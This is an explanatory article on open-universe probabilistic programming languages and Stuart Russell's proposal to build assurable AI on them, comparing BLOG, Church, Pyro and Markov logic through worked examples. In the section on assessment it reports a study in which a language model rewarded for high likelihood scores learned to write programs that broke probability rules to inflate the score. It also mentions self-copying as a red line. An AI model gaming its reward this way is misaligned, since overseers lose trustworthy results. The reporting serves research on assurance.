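# Open-universe probabilistic programming languages as a foundation for assurable AI

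## What open-universe probabilistic programs are, and why they are proposed for safe AI

An open-universe probabilistic program describes how some part of the world comes about, including how many things it contains. A computer combines that description with observations to work out what is probably there. Researchers have written such programs to track aircraft, sort out citations and distinguish nuclear tests from earthquakes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants to build general AI systems on these programs. He argues that people can read the programs' assumptions and check their reasoning.

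A radar screen shows five blips after one turn of the dish, and nobody knows how many aircraft are in the sky. The blips could come from five aircraft, from four aircraft and a false echo, from six aircraft of which one returned no signal, or (much less plausibly) from five false echoes in an empty sky.

Each of these explanations, once someone fills it in down to the position of every aircraft and the source of every blip, is a *possible world*: one complete description of what exists and how it all relates, as the model could have generated it. A probability model gives every possible world a share of the total probability before anyone looks at the screen. That is the *prior*. The five blips are the *evidence*. To take them into account, one strikes out every world that would have produced a different screen and scales up the rest until their shares again add up to one. The result is the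 *posterior*, and *inference* is the computation that leads to it. For any statement α about the sky and evidence e,

P(α | e) = P(α and e) / P(e),

where the probability of a statement is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true.

Russell's *Unifying Logic and Probability* models the radar problem with aircraft that arrive at random, a chance of detecting each one, and a stream of false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five aircraft on average, that each returns a blip nine times in ten, and that a sweep produces half a false echo on average, with both counts following the Poisson distribution (the usual choice for independent arrivals). Before the sweep, the probability of exactly five aircraft is 18%. After five blips it is 46%, with 22% for four aircraft and 20% for six, if we use only the number of blips and ignore their positions. Of the five blips expected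 on average, 4.5 come from aircraft, so each blip is real with probability 0.9. The number of aircraft the radar missed has a mean of 0.5 however many blips appear, so there is a 39% chance that it missed at least one.

Most databases cannot express that last possibility. They work in a *closed universe*, where the system starts with a full list of objects and their names. This rests on the assumptions that different names refer to different objects and that only the named objects exist. Russell gives the example of a system that holds two facts, that William's father is Bill and that Junior's father is Bill. If asked how many children Bill has, a database would return two. In an *open universe*, where the number and identity of the objects are uncertain, Bill could have any number of children from one upwards, because Junior may be William's nickname and Bill may have children whom no record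 mentions.

Closed-universe software has trouble when the data carry no reliable names. In 2002 CiteSeer, a search engine for scientific papers, reported more than 120 distinct books by Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig, because it built its records from citations full of errors. In *Safe AI*, Russell (2023) gives a computer security example in which a dishonest person opens many logins that all recommend one another, and the defender wants to know how many people are behind them. Sometimes the data contain no direct trace of the object, as when astronomers found Neptune because of the way Uranus moved.

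The drawback of an open universe is that its set of possible worlds is far larger and more varied. With two named objects and one relation that may or may not hold between any pair, a closed universe has exactly 16 possible worlds. An open universe has infinitely many, with different numbers of objects, and the model has to spread a total probability of one across all of them.

### Writing the model, leaving the computation to an engine

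Probabilistic programming languages let people write such models as programs. *Probabilistic Programming*, by Gordon, Henzinger and colleagues, describes a probabilistic program as an ordinary program that can also draw values at random and condition on observations. The program defines a probability distribution over worlds or over its own possible runs. The user writes the program, and the language's general-purpose engine does the inference.

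In a small example from Russell, the user writes code for rolling three dice, fixes their sum at 13, and asks for the probability that the second die is even. A *trace* is the record of all random choices in one run. Here a trace is three numbers, and all 216 traces are equally probable. Of these, 21 add up to 13, and in 12 of the 21 the second die is even, so the answer is 4/7. The user doesn't have to write any code to count the triples. With three dice, an engine can go through every case, but exact inference for the radar model is provably intractable, so the engine has to approximate.

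This division of labour is common across the field. Staton (2025), in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, lists statistical models (of Covid-19, of particle collisions) in one column and inference algorithms in another. The separation helps anyone who has to maintain or judge a system. If aircraft start to fly in formation, or to take off and land within view of the radar, the engineer makes small changes to the model and needs no new mathematical derivation. A radar specialist who has never seen the inference code can find the line that gives the chance of detection and object if it is wrong.

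### Russell's proposal

Russell's programme for turning these models into safe AI dates from 2022, when he received a senior fellowship from AI2050, a programme of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. In an interview the following year, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he described the aim as "well-founded" AI. By this he means AI that people can understand rigorously: how it works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. His collaborators are two Berkeley colleagues, Sanjit Seshia and Alvin Cheung. The project description, Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell*, names three ingredients:

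- expressive probabilistic programming languages
- a rigorous theory of how to design intelligent agents out of components
- formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system has a stated property

The same description calls the approach an "alternative bet" to deep learning, the training of large neural networks that dominates AI today. The bet rests on a hypothesis about intelligence as well as one about safety. Russell thinks a general-purpose system has to know things and reason with what it knows. His example is LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves. Its designers used their knowledge of physics because there were no earlier gravitational-wave observatories to learn from, let alone the billions of examples that a learning system might need.

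Russell's written testimony to the US Senate, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), gives a more technical definition. Well-founded systems build on a "rigorous, decomposable semantic substrate", in which every part has a stated meaning. One can reason about the parts separately, then derive the properties of the whole agent from the parts and the way they fit together. Russell mentions both logical and probabilistic systems as candidates, so probabilistic programs are one possible foundation for well-founded AI. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) compared the result to a nuclear power plant or an airplane, whose whole structure engineers can analyse. He also asked his audience to talk about making safe AI instead of making AI safe, which treats the AI as a given.

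A probabilistic program would deliver only part of this on its own. It specifies what the system knows, or at least assumes, and together with a documented engine it shows how the system reaches its conclusions. But a model of aircraft and blips contains no goals and no rule for choosing actions. Those have to come from elsewhere, which is presumably why the theory of components is on the list. Russell addresses goals in a separate line of research on "assistance games", in which a machine tries to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are.

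The published output is still thin. The project page lists five papers, from 2023 and 2024, and only one has probabilistic programs in its title. That paper, SMCP3, presents a better way to do approximate inference. Russell wrote it with several others, including Vikash Mansinghka, who helped create the language Church and whose group at MIT developed another language, Gen. None of the five papers has formal verification in its title.

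Russell repeated the argument at Oxford in February 2025, contrasting "semantically rigorous representations" with a giant black box, according to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*. A year later, according to the podcast summary in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), he called programs "massively more expressive and capable" than circuits, his word for neural networks. That is an argument about capability, but the more a language can express, the harder it is to verify arbitrary programs written in it.

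*Probabilistic Computation Project* (2026), a June statement from MIT's ProbComp, makes the more direct claim that probabilistic programs, unlike neural networks, "can report what they know, what they don't, and why". It adds that engineers can design them in modules, debug them and test them. But it also says that engineers write only part of the source code, and that other parts are learned from data or translated automatically from natural language. A model of a few dozen lines written by a radar engineer is easy to read. It is much less clear that a very large, machine-written model would be, and the statement gives no evidence on this.

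### What an assessor has to ask

In his Senate testimony, Russell said that a provider must show that a system meets stated safety criteria before anyone sells or deploys it. Safety engineers call the evidence that justifies confidence in such a claim *assurance*. The claim has to be about a particular system in a particular use. An undated essay, *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, imagines an AI agent that handles a charity's donor records and leaks nothing in 10,000 tests. One might conclude that no leak occurred in those tests, that the agent passed the test suite, that it will not leak in use, or that it cannot leak. People move from the weakest of these conclusions to the strongest without noticing. Even if real use exactly matches the tests, 10,000 tests without a leak are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level.

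Probabilistic programs are attractive because one can prove things about them, which in principle opens the way to claims of the "cannot" kind. But a sentence like "this radar system is safe" contains several claims, and a proof of one may say nothing about the others. An assessor needs separate answers to four questions:

1. Does the program define a probability distribution?
2. Does the computed answer follow from the program and the evidence?
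3. Does the model fit the world?
4. Does safety follow?

Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, makes a similar division. Its chapter on developing trustworthy systems has separate sections on defining a system's purpose, building the system, and assessing whether it works as specified.

A program that fails to define a distribution still runs and prints plausible numbers. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) shows that this failure can matter in practice. Current languages accept programs that, for instance, count the same observation twice, and the "probabilities" these programs assign to the possible data no longer add up to one. Karwowski and colleagues trained a language model to write probabilistic programs and rewarded it when a program reported a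 high probability for the data. Within the first few steps of both training runs, the model was producing programs that raised the score by breaking the rules of probability and did not explain the data any better. A careful human modeller would not write such code, but much of the enthusiasm for these languages in 2026 is about machines writing the models.

Even if the radar program is sound in this respect, the inference engine may get the answer wrong. A common approximate method takes a random walk among possible worlds and counts how often each kind of world turns up. Russell notes that under certain conditions the counts converge to the true posterior in the limit, but a radar system must answer after finitely many steps. An engine that starts from five aircraft and rarely tries adding a sixth could put the chance of an unseen aircraft near zero when the model implies 39%, and reading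 the model's text would not reveal the error.

Suppose rain produces 4.5 false echoes per sweep, but the model still assumes 0.5. The program defines a valid distribution and the engine computes it exactly, yet the answer is still 46% for five aircraft. With the right rate, the most probable number would be three, at 30%, and five would drop to 9%. This mismatch between the model's assumptions and the world is called *misspecification*, and only data from the world can expose it. Russell told an audience in 2024 that with systems that are safe by construction, "we don't have to do any testing". That could hold for the code but not for the rate of false echoes, and aviation, his favourite comparison, involves a great deal of testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell co-wrote, makes a narrower claim, that the proof shows a system meets its safety specification "relative to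 the world model".

Finally, an exact answer from a correct model can still lead to an accident. In the original example, the model and the answer were both correct, and the chance of an unseen aircraft was 39%. Given that same posterior, a tool that clears a pilot to descend wherever the screen looks empty would be dangerous, while one that waits for further sweeps might be acceptable. Judging what a system does with the probability requires a statement of what counts as safe. In a January 2026 interview, Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell said that AI companies should have to prove their systems safe and beneficial, but that "safe" is difficult to define exactly for AI, whereas it is fairly simple to define for an aircraft. In the 2024 talk, he gets around this difficulty by starting with "red lines", obviously unacceptable behaviours that can be defined reasonably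 clearly, such as a system copying itself without permission. For the radar tool, a comparable rule might forbid any descent while the probability of an undetected aircraft in that airspace is above a stated limit.

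## Writing a model with unknown objects in BLOG

All four questions are about a written model, so an assessor has to be able to read one. BLOG, short for Bayesian logic, is a good first language because it has only a few kinds of statement. Milch, Marthi and colleagues designed it for open universes (*BLOG*, 2005).

A BLOG model describes a process for building a random world. Some steps add objects, and others set the properties of existing objects. *The BLOG Language Reference* (Li and Russell, 2014) describes version 0.9, which has eight kinds of statement. They declare types, name known objects, declare functions (fixed, random or "origin"), give the numbers of objects, supply evidence and specify queries.

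### Burglaries and earthquakes

A standard teaching example, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a house alarm that burglars usually set off and earthquakes sometimes do. Pearl's version has one house. Russell extends it to an unknown number of geological fault regions, from one to three, with an unknown number of houses in each, from zero to four. With the declarations that he leaves out for brevity, the model looks like this:

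```
type Region;
type House;
origin Region FaultRegion(House);

#Region ~ UniformInt(1, 3);
#House(FaultRegion = r) ~ UniformInt(0, 4);

random Boolean Earthquake(Region r) ~ BooleanDistrib(0.002);
random Boolean Burglary(House h) ~ BooleanDistrib(0.003);
random Boolean Alarm(House h) ~
  case [Burglary(h), Earthquake(FaultRegion(h))] in {
    [true, true]   -> BooleanDistrib(0.9),
    [true, false]  -> BooleanDistrib(0.8),
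    [false, true]  -> BooleanDistrib(0.4),
    [false, false] -> BooleanDistrib(0.01)
  };
```

The `type` lines name the kinds of object. The two lines that begin with `#` are *number statements*, and `~` means "is drawn from". The first number statement makes one, two or three regions equally likely. The second applies once to each region that exists and sets the number of houses there.

`FaultRegion` is an *origin function*, which maps each house to the region that generated it. It needs no separate random step because its value for a house is set when that house is created.

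The last three statements are *dependency statements*. Each one gives the probabilities for a single property of every object of the right type, so one alarm rule covers all the houses. An alarm rings with probability 0.9 after both a burglary and an earthquake, 0.8 after a burglary alone, 0.4 after an earthquake alone, and 0.01 after neither. The term `Earthquake(FaultRegion(h))` means an earthquake in the region of house h, so only houses in the same region share a possible cause of alarm.

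The order of statements in a file does not affect their meaning. In this respect, a BLOG model is more like a set of equations than an ordinary program.

Number statements can depend on other features of the world. In one of Li and Russell's examples, the number of fleas on a dog follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is twice the dog's weight. Objects can also generate objects of their own type. Milch (2007), in *Introduction to BLOG Syntax*, models a population in which every male–female pair has a random number of offspring. Such a world may contain infinitely many individuals, although each step adds only finitely many.

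### Building a world and finding its probability

A possible world of the burglary model specifies the number of regions, the number of houses in each region, and the value of every property of every object that exists. The number of values therefore varies between worlds. A world with one region and no houses has three values, while a world with three regions and four houses in each has 31.

To count the worlds, start with one region. The earthquake happens or it doesn't, which makes two possibilities. Each house has four states (burgled or not, ringing or silent), so h houses have 4^h between them. With zero to four houses, a region has

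2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 682

configurations. Allowing for one, two or three regions, the total is

682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374.

Russell gives that figure for the worlds with non-zero probability. The model's vocabulary also allows infinitely many others, such as worlds with ten regions, but the number statements assign them zero probability.

Generating a world means drawing the values one at a time, causes before effects, and multiplying their probabilities. Russell prints one example, which appears here with the alarms added:

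| Variable | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Number of regions | 2 | 0.3333 |
| Earthquake in region 1 | no | 0.998 |
| Earthquake in region 2 | no | 0.998 |
| Number of houses in region 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Number of houses in region 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Burglary at the house in region 1 | no | 0.997 |
| Burglary at the house in region 2 | yes | 0.003 |
| **Product of these seven** | | **0.0000397** |
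| Alarm at the house in region 1 | silent | 0.99 |
| Alarm at the house in region 2 | rings | 0.8 |
| **Product of all nine** | | **0.0000315** |

Russell's table stops after the burglaries, and he gives 0.0000397 as the probability of the world. But the model also has an alarm in each house, so this figure is the total probability of four worlds that differ in which alarms ring. The world in the table, where only the burgled house's alarm rings, accounts for four fifths of that total.

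Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if there is exactly one way to build each world. BLOG ensures this through what Russell calls a "slightly baroque construction", in which each object's identity includes its origin. The third house in the second region is written ⟨House, ⟨FaultRegion, ⟨Region, 2⟩⟩, 3⟩. The inner tuple ⟨Region, 2⟩ has no origin because regions are not generated from earlier objects.

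If the houses were only numbered, with no record of which region they came from, a world with two regions and three houses could arise in four ways, with none, one, two or all three of the houses coming from the first region. Its probability would be a sum over these four cases, and in larger models such sums would soon become unmanageable. When each house's origin is part of the world, the four cases are different worlds, and we can find the probability of each by multiplying.

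Milch also forbids two number statements for the same type from using the same set of origin functions, so an object's origins always identify the statement that generated it. *Discrete-Continuous Mixtures in Probabilistic Programming* (2018), a later formal treatment, requires an assignment of values to be consistent. The assignment cannot use objects that do not exist, such as the fourth house in a region with only three, and every origin function must return the true generating object. Each consistent assignment then defines exactly one possible world.

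The drawback is that many worlds are near-duplicates. A region where house 1 is burgled and house 2 is not counts as different from the reverse, although only the numbering distinguishes them. Ignoring the numbering of houses and regions would cut the 317,680,374 worlds to 477,190. The inference engine in *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures* (Milch and Russell, 2012) avoids such duplicates by leaving out the numbering of interchangeable objects.

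### Adding evidence and asking a question

So far the model gives only prior probabilities. An `obs` statement adds evidence, and a `query` statement asks for a posterior. Evidence about unknown objects takes some care, because the objects have no names until somebody observes them. Suppose a guard can see that exactly two alarms are ringing:

```
obs {h for House h: Alarm(h)} = {A, B};
query Earthquake(FaultRegion(A));
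query Burglary(A);
```

The first line specifies that exactly two houses have ringing alarms and names them A and B. It does not specify how many other houses there are.

Before any alarm, the probability of an earthquake in a given region is 0.2%. If exactly one alarm rings, the probability of an earthquake in that house's region rises to 2.7%, and if a second one rings, it rises to 32%. The probability of a burglary at house A falls from 19% with one alarm to 13% with two, because an earthquake would account for both alarms. Nobody has observed whether A and B are in the same region, but the probability that they are is 60%. These results follow from the possibility that the two houses share a region, not from a rule in the program about pairs of alarms.

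Those figures take a page of arithmetic, but an urn problem is short enough to work through completely. Milch uses it to introduce BLOG, as do Li and Russell. An urn holds one to four balls, each number equally likely, and each ball is blue with probability 1/2 and otherwise green. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. Both draws are blue. The problem is to infer how many balls are in the urn and whether the same ball was drawn twice.

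```
type Ball;
type Draw;
distinct Draw First, Second;
#Ball ~ UniformInt(1, 4);
random Boolean Blue(Ball b) ~ BooleanDistrib(0.5);
random Ball Drawn(Draw d) ~ UniformChoice({b for Ball b});

obs Blue(Drawn(First)) = true;
obs Blue(Drawn(Second)) = true;
query size({b for Ball b});
query Drawn(First) == Drawn(Second);
```

The word `distinct` introduces the two draws by name, since we know about them from the start. The balls get no names.

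With n balls in the urn, the second draw brings up the same ball with probability 1/n. In that case the colours are bound to agree, and both are blue with probability 1/2. Otherwise there are two separate balls, and both are blue with probability 1/4. So

P(both blue | n) = (1/n) × 1/2 + (1 − 1/n) × 1/4 = (n + 1) / 4n.

Each n has a prior probability of 1/4. The third column below is the likelihood for each n multiplied by this prior. Dividing each entry by the column's total, 0.3802, gives the posterior.

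| Balls in the urn | P(both blue, given this number) | Times prior of 1/4 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.1250 | 0.329 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.0938 | 0.247 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.0833 | 0.219 |
| 4 | 0.313 | 0.0781 | 0.205 |

For the second query, the chance of drawing the same ball twice is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.521 before anyone sees a colour. The chance that it's the same ball and blue is half of that, 0.2604. Dividing by 0.3802 gives 0.685. Colours alone therefore give the observer information about how many balls exist and which draws involved the same one. If the second ball had been green, the probability of a single ball would have dropped to zero, and four would have been the most probable number, at 0.391.

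Li and Russell's own version is harder. It has eight draws, and the observer gets the colour wrong a fifth of the time, which makes 282,135,040 possible worlds. For alternating blue and green observations, they print the engine's posterior to sixteen or more decimal places. To three decimal places, the engine's probabilities for one to four balls are 0.077, 0.275, 0.307 and 0.341, and the exact ones are 0.077, 0.269, 0.313 and 0.341. The engine's answer is usable, but most of the printed digits are meaningless, and an assessor would not see this from the output.

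### What a reviewer can read in the text

The burglary model takes up about half a page. Someone who knows about alarms or earthquakes, and has never written a program, could learn to go through it and object to particular lines. Such a reviewer would look for:

- **The kinds of thing that can exist.** Every object of a user-defined type has to come from a `distinct` declaration or a number statement. Here there are only regions and houses. A passing lorry that shakes three houses at once doesn't exist in this model, and the 0.01 for unexplained alarms has to cover it, one house at a time.
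- **What depends on what.** The right-hand side of each dependency statement contains all the direct influences on a property. The one for `Burglary` contains none, so the model has no gangs that work their way down a street. Nor does an earthquake in one region make an earthquake in the next any more probable.
- **Every number assumed.** There are six probabilities and four limits (one to three regions, zero to four houses).

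The model's limits need more scrutiny than its probabilities. If the true chance of a burglary is 0.004 instead of 0.003, the answers change a little. But the model allows at most twelve houses, so if thirteen alarms ring, the evidence has probability zero and the posterior is undefined because computing it requires dividing by zero. A Poisson distribution for the number of houses would remove this problem, though it would give the model infinitely many possible worlds.

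BLOG makes some assumptions that are easy to miss. Under Milch's rules, when a dependency statement has an `if` but no `else`, the default value is false for a yes-or-no property and "null" for anything else. In a number statement, the default is zero. If the probabilities in a table of categories don't add up to one, BLOG rescales them, so a mistyped digit in one probability changes all the others without producing an error message.

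A modeller can also write a distribution in separate Java code, so that only its name appears in the model. Milch's model for matching citations draws the number of researchers from `NumResearchersPrior` and the wording of each citation from `NoisyCitationGrammar`. A reader has to open the Java files to find the model's assumptions about spelling mistakes. The text of the burglary model therefore shows every assumption, but the text of a realistic model shows only some of them.

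The assumptions are easier to see than their consequences. For example, few readers would guess from those ten numbers that when a single alarm rings, the probability of a burglary is less than one in five.

### The dispute with Markov logic

BLOG has competitors that also combine logic with probability. The best known is Markov logic, which attaches a weight to each of a set of logical rules. In an example from Domingos and Lowd (2019), in *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic*, "smoking causes cancer" has a weight of 1.5 and "friends of friends are friends" a weight of 0.7. A world that breaks a rule becomes less probable without becoming impossible. The probability of a world x is

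P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x)),

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ(x) is the number of cases in which the rule holds in x, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With one person and only the smoking rule, a smoker gets cancer with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or 82%.

Markov logic has an advantage over BLOG because its rules may contradict each other or form cycles. In BLOG, a cause must have its value before its effect does, so it is awkward to write that if Ann likes Bob, then Bob probably likes Ann, and vice versa. Milch and Russell (2007) acknowledge this as the drawback of their approach in *First-Order Probabilistic Languages*.

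Russell's objection to Markov logic is that weights learned in one scenario do not carry over to scenarios with a different number of objects. He adds that irrelevant extra objects can change the answer to a query by any amount. Milch and Russell's survey works through a case. One researcher in five is brilliant. Conferences accept 80% of papers by brilliant researchers and 30% of papers by the rest. A learning program sees only researchers with exactly one paper each, and it may settle on these factors (the exponentials of Markov logic's weights) for each pair of a researcher and a paper:

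| | Paper accepted | Paper rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Author brilliant | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Author not brilliant | 0.24 | 0.56 |

The table is correct for an author with one paper, because its rows add up to 0.2 and 0.8. For an author with two papers, the table applies twice, so the totals become 0.2² and 0.8² and the probability that the author is brilliant drops to about 0.06. With five papers, it drops to about 0.001. No acceptance decisions are known yet, so the probability falls only because the author wrote more papers. In a BLOG model, it stays at 0.2 for any number of papers.

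After Russell's article appeared in the July 2015 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, Pedro Domingos, Kristian Kersting, Raymond Mooney and Jude Shavlik objected in a letter to the magazine. They complained that he had never mentioned statistical relational learning, the field devoted to learning models that combine logic and probability. They said the field had many efficient algorithms for inference and for learning the structure of models, whereas Russell had called inference too slow and structure learning little understood. They also argued that Markov logic can express any first-order Bayesian network, the family to which BLOG's dependency statements belong, so it cannot have a problem with varying numbers of objects that those networks avoid.

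The letter also mentioned an older tradition of logic programs with probabilities, including David Poole's ICL and Taisuke Sato's PRISM. De Raedt and Kimmig (2013) write the alarm problem in that style in *Probabilistic Programming Concepts*. Facts such as `0.1 :: burglary` carry probabilities, and ordinary logical rules connect them to the alarm and to neighbours who telephone when they hear it. In their version, the probability of a burglary given that the neighbour Mary calls is 0.357. Their program is at least as short and readable as the BLOG one, so brevity and readability are not unique to BLOG.

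Russell replied that his article had referred to 10 of the 13 chapters on languages and systems in a standard book on statistical relational learning. He also rejected the idea of efficient general algorithms, because the problems in question include the Halting Problem, which no algorithm can solve. That is a fair point about the general case, but it doesn't show that existing algorithms fail on the models people actually write. In his published response, he doesn't address the argument about varying numbers of objects.

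Domingos and Lowd returned to that argument four years later. They write that varying numbers of objects cause no trouble if one normalises the weights locally so that they behave like conditional probabilities. They add that even without this step Markov logic is quite robust in practice, because the number of relations per object varies much less than the number of objects.

Milch and Russell's example is consistent with the first part of this answer, because suitable factors exist for it: 0.2 and 0.8 for the researcher, and 0.8, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for the paper. But data with one paper per author do not favour these factors over the bad ones during learning. Russell's objection therefore holds for weights learned from uniform data without local normalisation, but it is wrong as a claim about what Markov logic can express.

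Local normalisation also makes a model easier to review. Besides the table above, the badly learned model has a separate pair of factors for whether a researcher is brilliant, and both are 1. A reviewer who knows that one researcher in five is brilliant can't check this against any number in the model, because the 20% results from the other table. With local normalisation, a specialist can check the numbers one at a time.

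Domingos and Lowd say that people who work with Markov logic typically assume a closed universe. They consider this assumption reasonable for most applications and point to extensions that relax it. An engineer looking for aircraft that the radar missed would need such an extension from the start, whereas in BLOG an ordinary number statement is enough.

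## Choosing between BLOG, Church, Pyro and Gen

Most probabilistic programming languages can express most models. De Raedt and Kimmig note that the languages often have very similar expressive power, and that the differences worth studying are in their concepts and the inference methods these allow. An engineer who wants to build the radar system therefore has to compare them by how much of the model another person can read, which mistakes the tools catch, how fast inference runs, and whether anyone still maintains the software.

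The radar task is a good test because both the number of aircraft and the source of each blip are unknown. The versions below keep the earlier rates (90% detection, an average of 0.5 false echoes per sweep) and place the aircraft in a corridor 100 km long.

### The radar model in BLOG

Russell gives a radar model of seven statements. Adapted to the corridor, with declarations and illustrative numbers added, it looks like this:

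```
type Aircraft;
type Blip;
origin Timestep Entry(Aircraft);
origin Aircraft Source(Blip);
origin Timestep Time(Blip);

#Aircraft(Entry = t) ~ Poisson(0.1);
random Boolean InFlight(Aircraft a, Timestep t) ~
  if t == Entry(a) then true
  else if t == @0 then false
  else InFlight(a, Prev(t)) & !Leaves(a, Prev(t));
random Boolean Leaves(Aircraft a, Timestep t) ~
  if InFlight(a, t) then BooleanDistrib(0.02);
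random Real X(Aircraft a, Timestep t) ~
  if t == Entry(a) then UniformReal(0, 100)
  else if InFlight(a, t) then Gaussian(X(a, Prev(t)), 4);
#Blip(Source = a, Time = t) ~
  if InFlight(a, t) then Bernoulli(0.9);
#Blip(Time = t) ~ Poisson(0.5);
random Real Z(Blip b) ~
  if Source(b) == null then UniformReal(0, 100)
  else Gaussian(X(Source(b), Time(b)), 1);
```

On average, 0.1 new aircraft arrive per sweep. Each aircraft leaves with probability 0.02 per sweep, so it stays for 50 sweeps on average, and the corridor holds an average of five aircraft in the long run. `X` is the true position of an aircraft and `Z` is the measured position of a blip. Blips have two number statements, one for echoes from an aircraft and one for false alarms, which have no source. Russell's version also lets the chance of detection depend on the state of the aircraft.

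BLOG is a declarative language in the sense used in *Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Kumar, 2022). Every line of the text above describes aircraft or radar, with nothing about search or sampling.

One of those claims is probably wrong. The arrival rate is the same at every time step, including the first, so the sky is almost empty when the radar starts. At the first sweep the model expects 0.1 aircraft, and it takes about 35 sweeps to reach even half of the long-run five. On rates alone, a blip in the first sweep is real with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.5), or 15%, compared with 90% later on. Repeated blips in the same place would soon correct this, but a tool that acts on the first sweep would treat real aircraft as noise. Russell's version has the same feature if its clock starts with the first sweep. The repair takes one line:

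```
#Aircraft(Entry = t) ~ if t == @0 then Poisson(5) else Poisson(0.1);
```

A reviewer could also object that the aircraft never affect one another. Russell points out that dependent trajectories would let the system infer objects that produce no signal. If one aircraft swerves, for instance, it may be avoiding another that the radar missed.

The evidence takes the same form as it did for the ringing alarms:

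```
obs {b for Blip b: Time(b) == @0} = {B1, B2, B3, B4, B5};
obs Z(B1) = 12.4;
query size({a for Aircraft a: InFlight(a, @0)});
```

The radar operator knows about the five blips but not their sources, and the first line gives exactly that information. This step is more complicated in the other three languages.

BLOG's main weakness is speed. Russell wrote that generic inference for BLOG and similar languages "remains too slow", and that most real applications need a special-purpose *proposal*, the distribution from which the algorithm draws its next candidate world. He also reported that compiling a BLOG model into specialised code made inference more than 100 times faster.

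### Church: a world is a run of the program

Noah Goodman, Vikash Mansinghka and colleagues introduced Church in 2008. It extends Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, with random functions such as `flip`, which returns true with a given probability. For a single sweep, the radar model is short:

```
(define num-aircraft (poisson 5))
(define position  (mem (lambda (a) (uniform 0 100))))
(define detected? (mem (lambda (a) (flip 0.9))))

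(define real-blips
  (map (lambda (a) (gaussian (position a) 1))
       (filter detected? (iota num-aircraft))))
(define false-blips
  (repeat (poisson 0.5) (lambda () (uniform 0 100))))
(define screen (append real-blips false-blips))
```

Church has no number statement, so the program draws a number, makes a list of that length and treats the entries as aircraft. The trace of a run takes the place of a possible world.

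In Church, `mem` memoizes a function, which means the program stores the result of the first call with a given argument and returns it on later calls with the same argument. Without `mem`, each call to `(position 0)` would draw a new position for the same aircraft. Russell explains that in BLOG every term has one value in a given world, so f(1) = f(1) is true by definition. Church treats the two calls as separate pieces of the trace, so the equality may be false unless every random function is memoized.

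Forgetting `mem` can be dangerous. Suppose aircraft 0 is known to exist and to have caused a blip at km 50, and another aircraft wants to descend there. A safety check asks whether aircraft 0 is within 5 km of that point:

```
(< (abs (- (position 0) 50)) 5)
```

With `mem`, the answer is almost certainly yes, since the measurement error is only about 1 km. Without `mem`, the check draws a new position unrelated to the blip, so the probability of yes is 10% whatever the radar shows. In both cases the program defines a proper distribution and produces no error message.

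The aircraft in this program are also just integers, starting at zero. If there are five aircraft, `(position 7)` still returns a position, even though aircraft 7 does not exist. Russell's Church version of the burglary model avoids some of this problem by defining record types for regions and houses, so a careful programmer can add the protection that BLOG's types have built in.

Evidence in Church is a condition on the trace. About 18% of runs satisfy the condition `(= (length screen) 5)`, so even an engine that reran the program and threw away the failures would soon have an answer. This doesn't work for measured positions, because position is continuous and the probability that a run produces a blip at exactly 12.4 km is zero. The engineer has to fix the result of one particular `gaussian` call instead, which requires deciding which aircraft the blip came from.

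Church's engine handles every program the same way, by changing one random choice in the current trace at a time. Any program can therefore run without a custom algorithm, but the method is not tailored to radar. Russell credits Church with getting cognitive scientists interested in models of complex learning and with opening links to the theory of computability. For assurance, Church is a small language with a clear central idea, but it offers less protection against mistakes than BLOG.

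### Pyro: a list of possible aircraft

Eli Bingham and colleagues published Pyro in 2018, when most of them worked at Uber. Pyro models are Python programs that use PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. According to Pyro's introduction, the language's main method is stochastic variational inference, which can handle models and datasets that used to be too large.

In this method the engineer writes a second program next to the model, called the *guide*. The guide makes random choices with the same names as the model's unobserved choices, but from distributions with adjustable parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the quantity

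ELBO = E[log p(z, x) − log q(z)],

where x is the evidence, z is a set of values for the unobserved choices, p is the model's probability, q is the guide's, and the average E runs over values that the guide draws. If the guide is flexible enough, the maximum is reached when q equals the posterior.

The model may also contain adjustable parameters. Pyro's *SVI Part I* describes how the guide then follows a posterior that changes during training. An assessor of such a system needs the trained parameter values as well as the source code, which may contain only the starting values.

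A Pyro model can draw the number of aircraft from a Poisson distribution and loop over them, as a Church program can. Inference is harder, because gradient methods need quantities that vary smoothly and the number of aircraft is a whole number. Pyro's *Inference with Discrete Latent Variables* covers the usual remedy, which is to sum over all values of the discrete variable, but a Poisson variable has infinitely many possible values.

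Pyro's documentation includes a tutorial called *Tracking an Unknown Number of Objects*. It gets around the problem by setting a maximum. In the same style, the start of a model for one sweep of our radar would be:

```python
MAX = 10

def radar(blips):
    with pyro.plate("aircraft", MAX):
        exists = pyro.sample("exists", dist.Bernoulli(5 / MAX))
        with poutine.mask(mask=exists.bool()):
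            x = pyro.sample("x", dist.Uniform(0., 100.))
    with pyro.plate("blips", len(blips)):
        source = pyro.sample("source",
                             dist.Categorical(torch.ones(MAX + 1)))
        is_false_alarm = (source == MAX)
        # further lines score the measured positions
```

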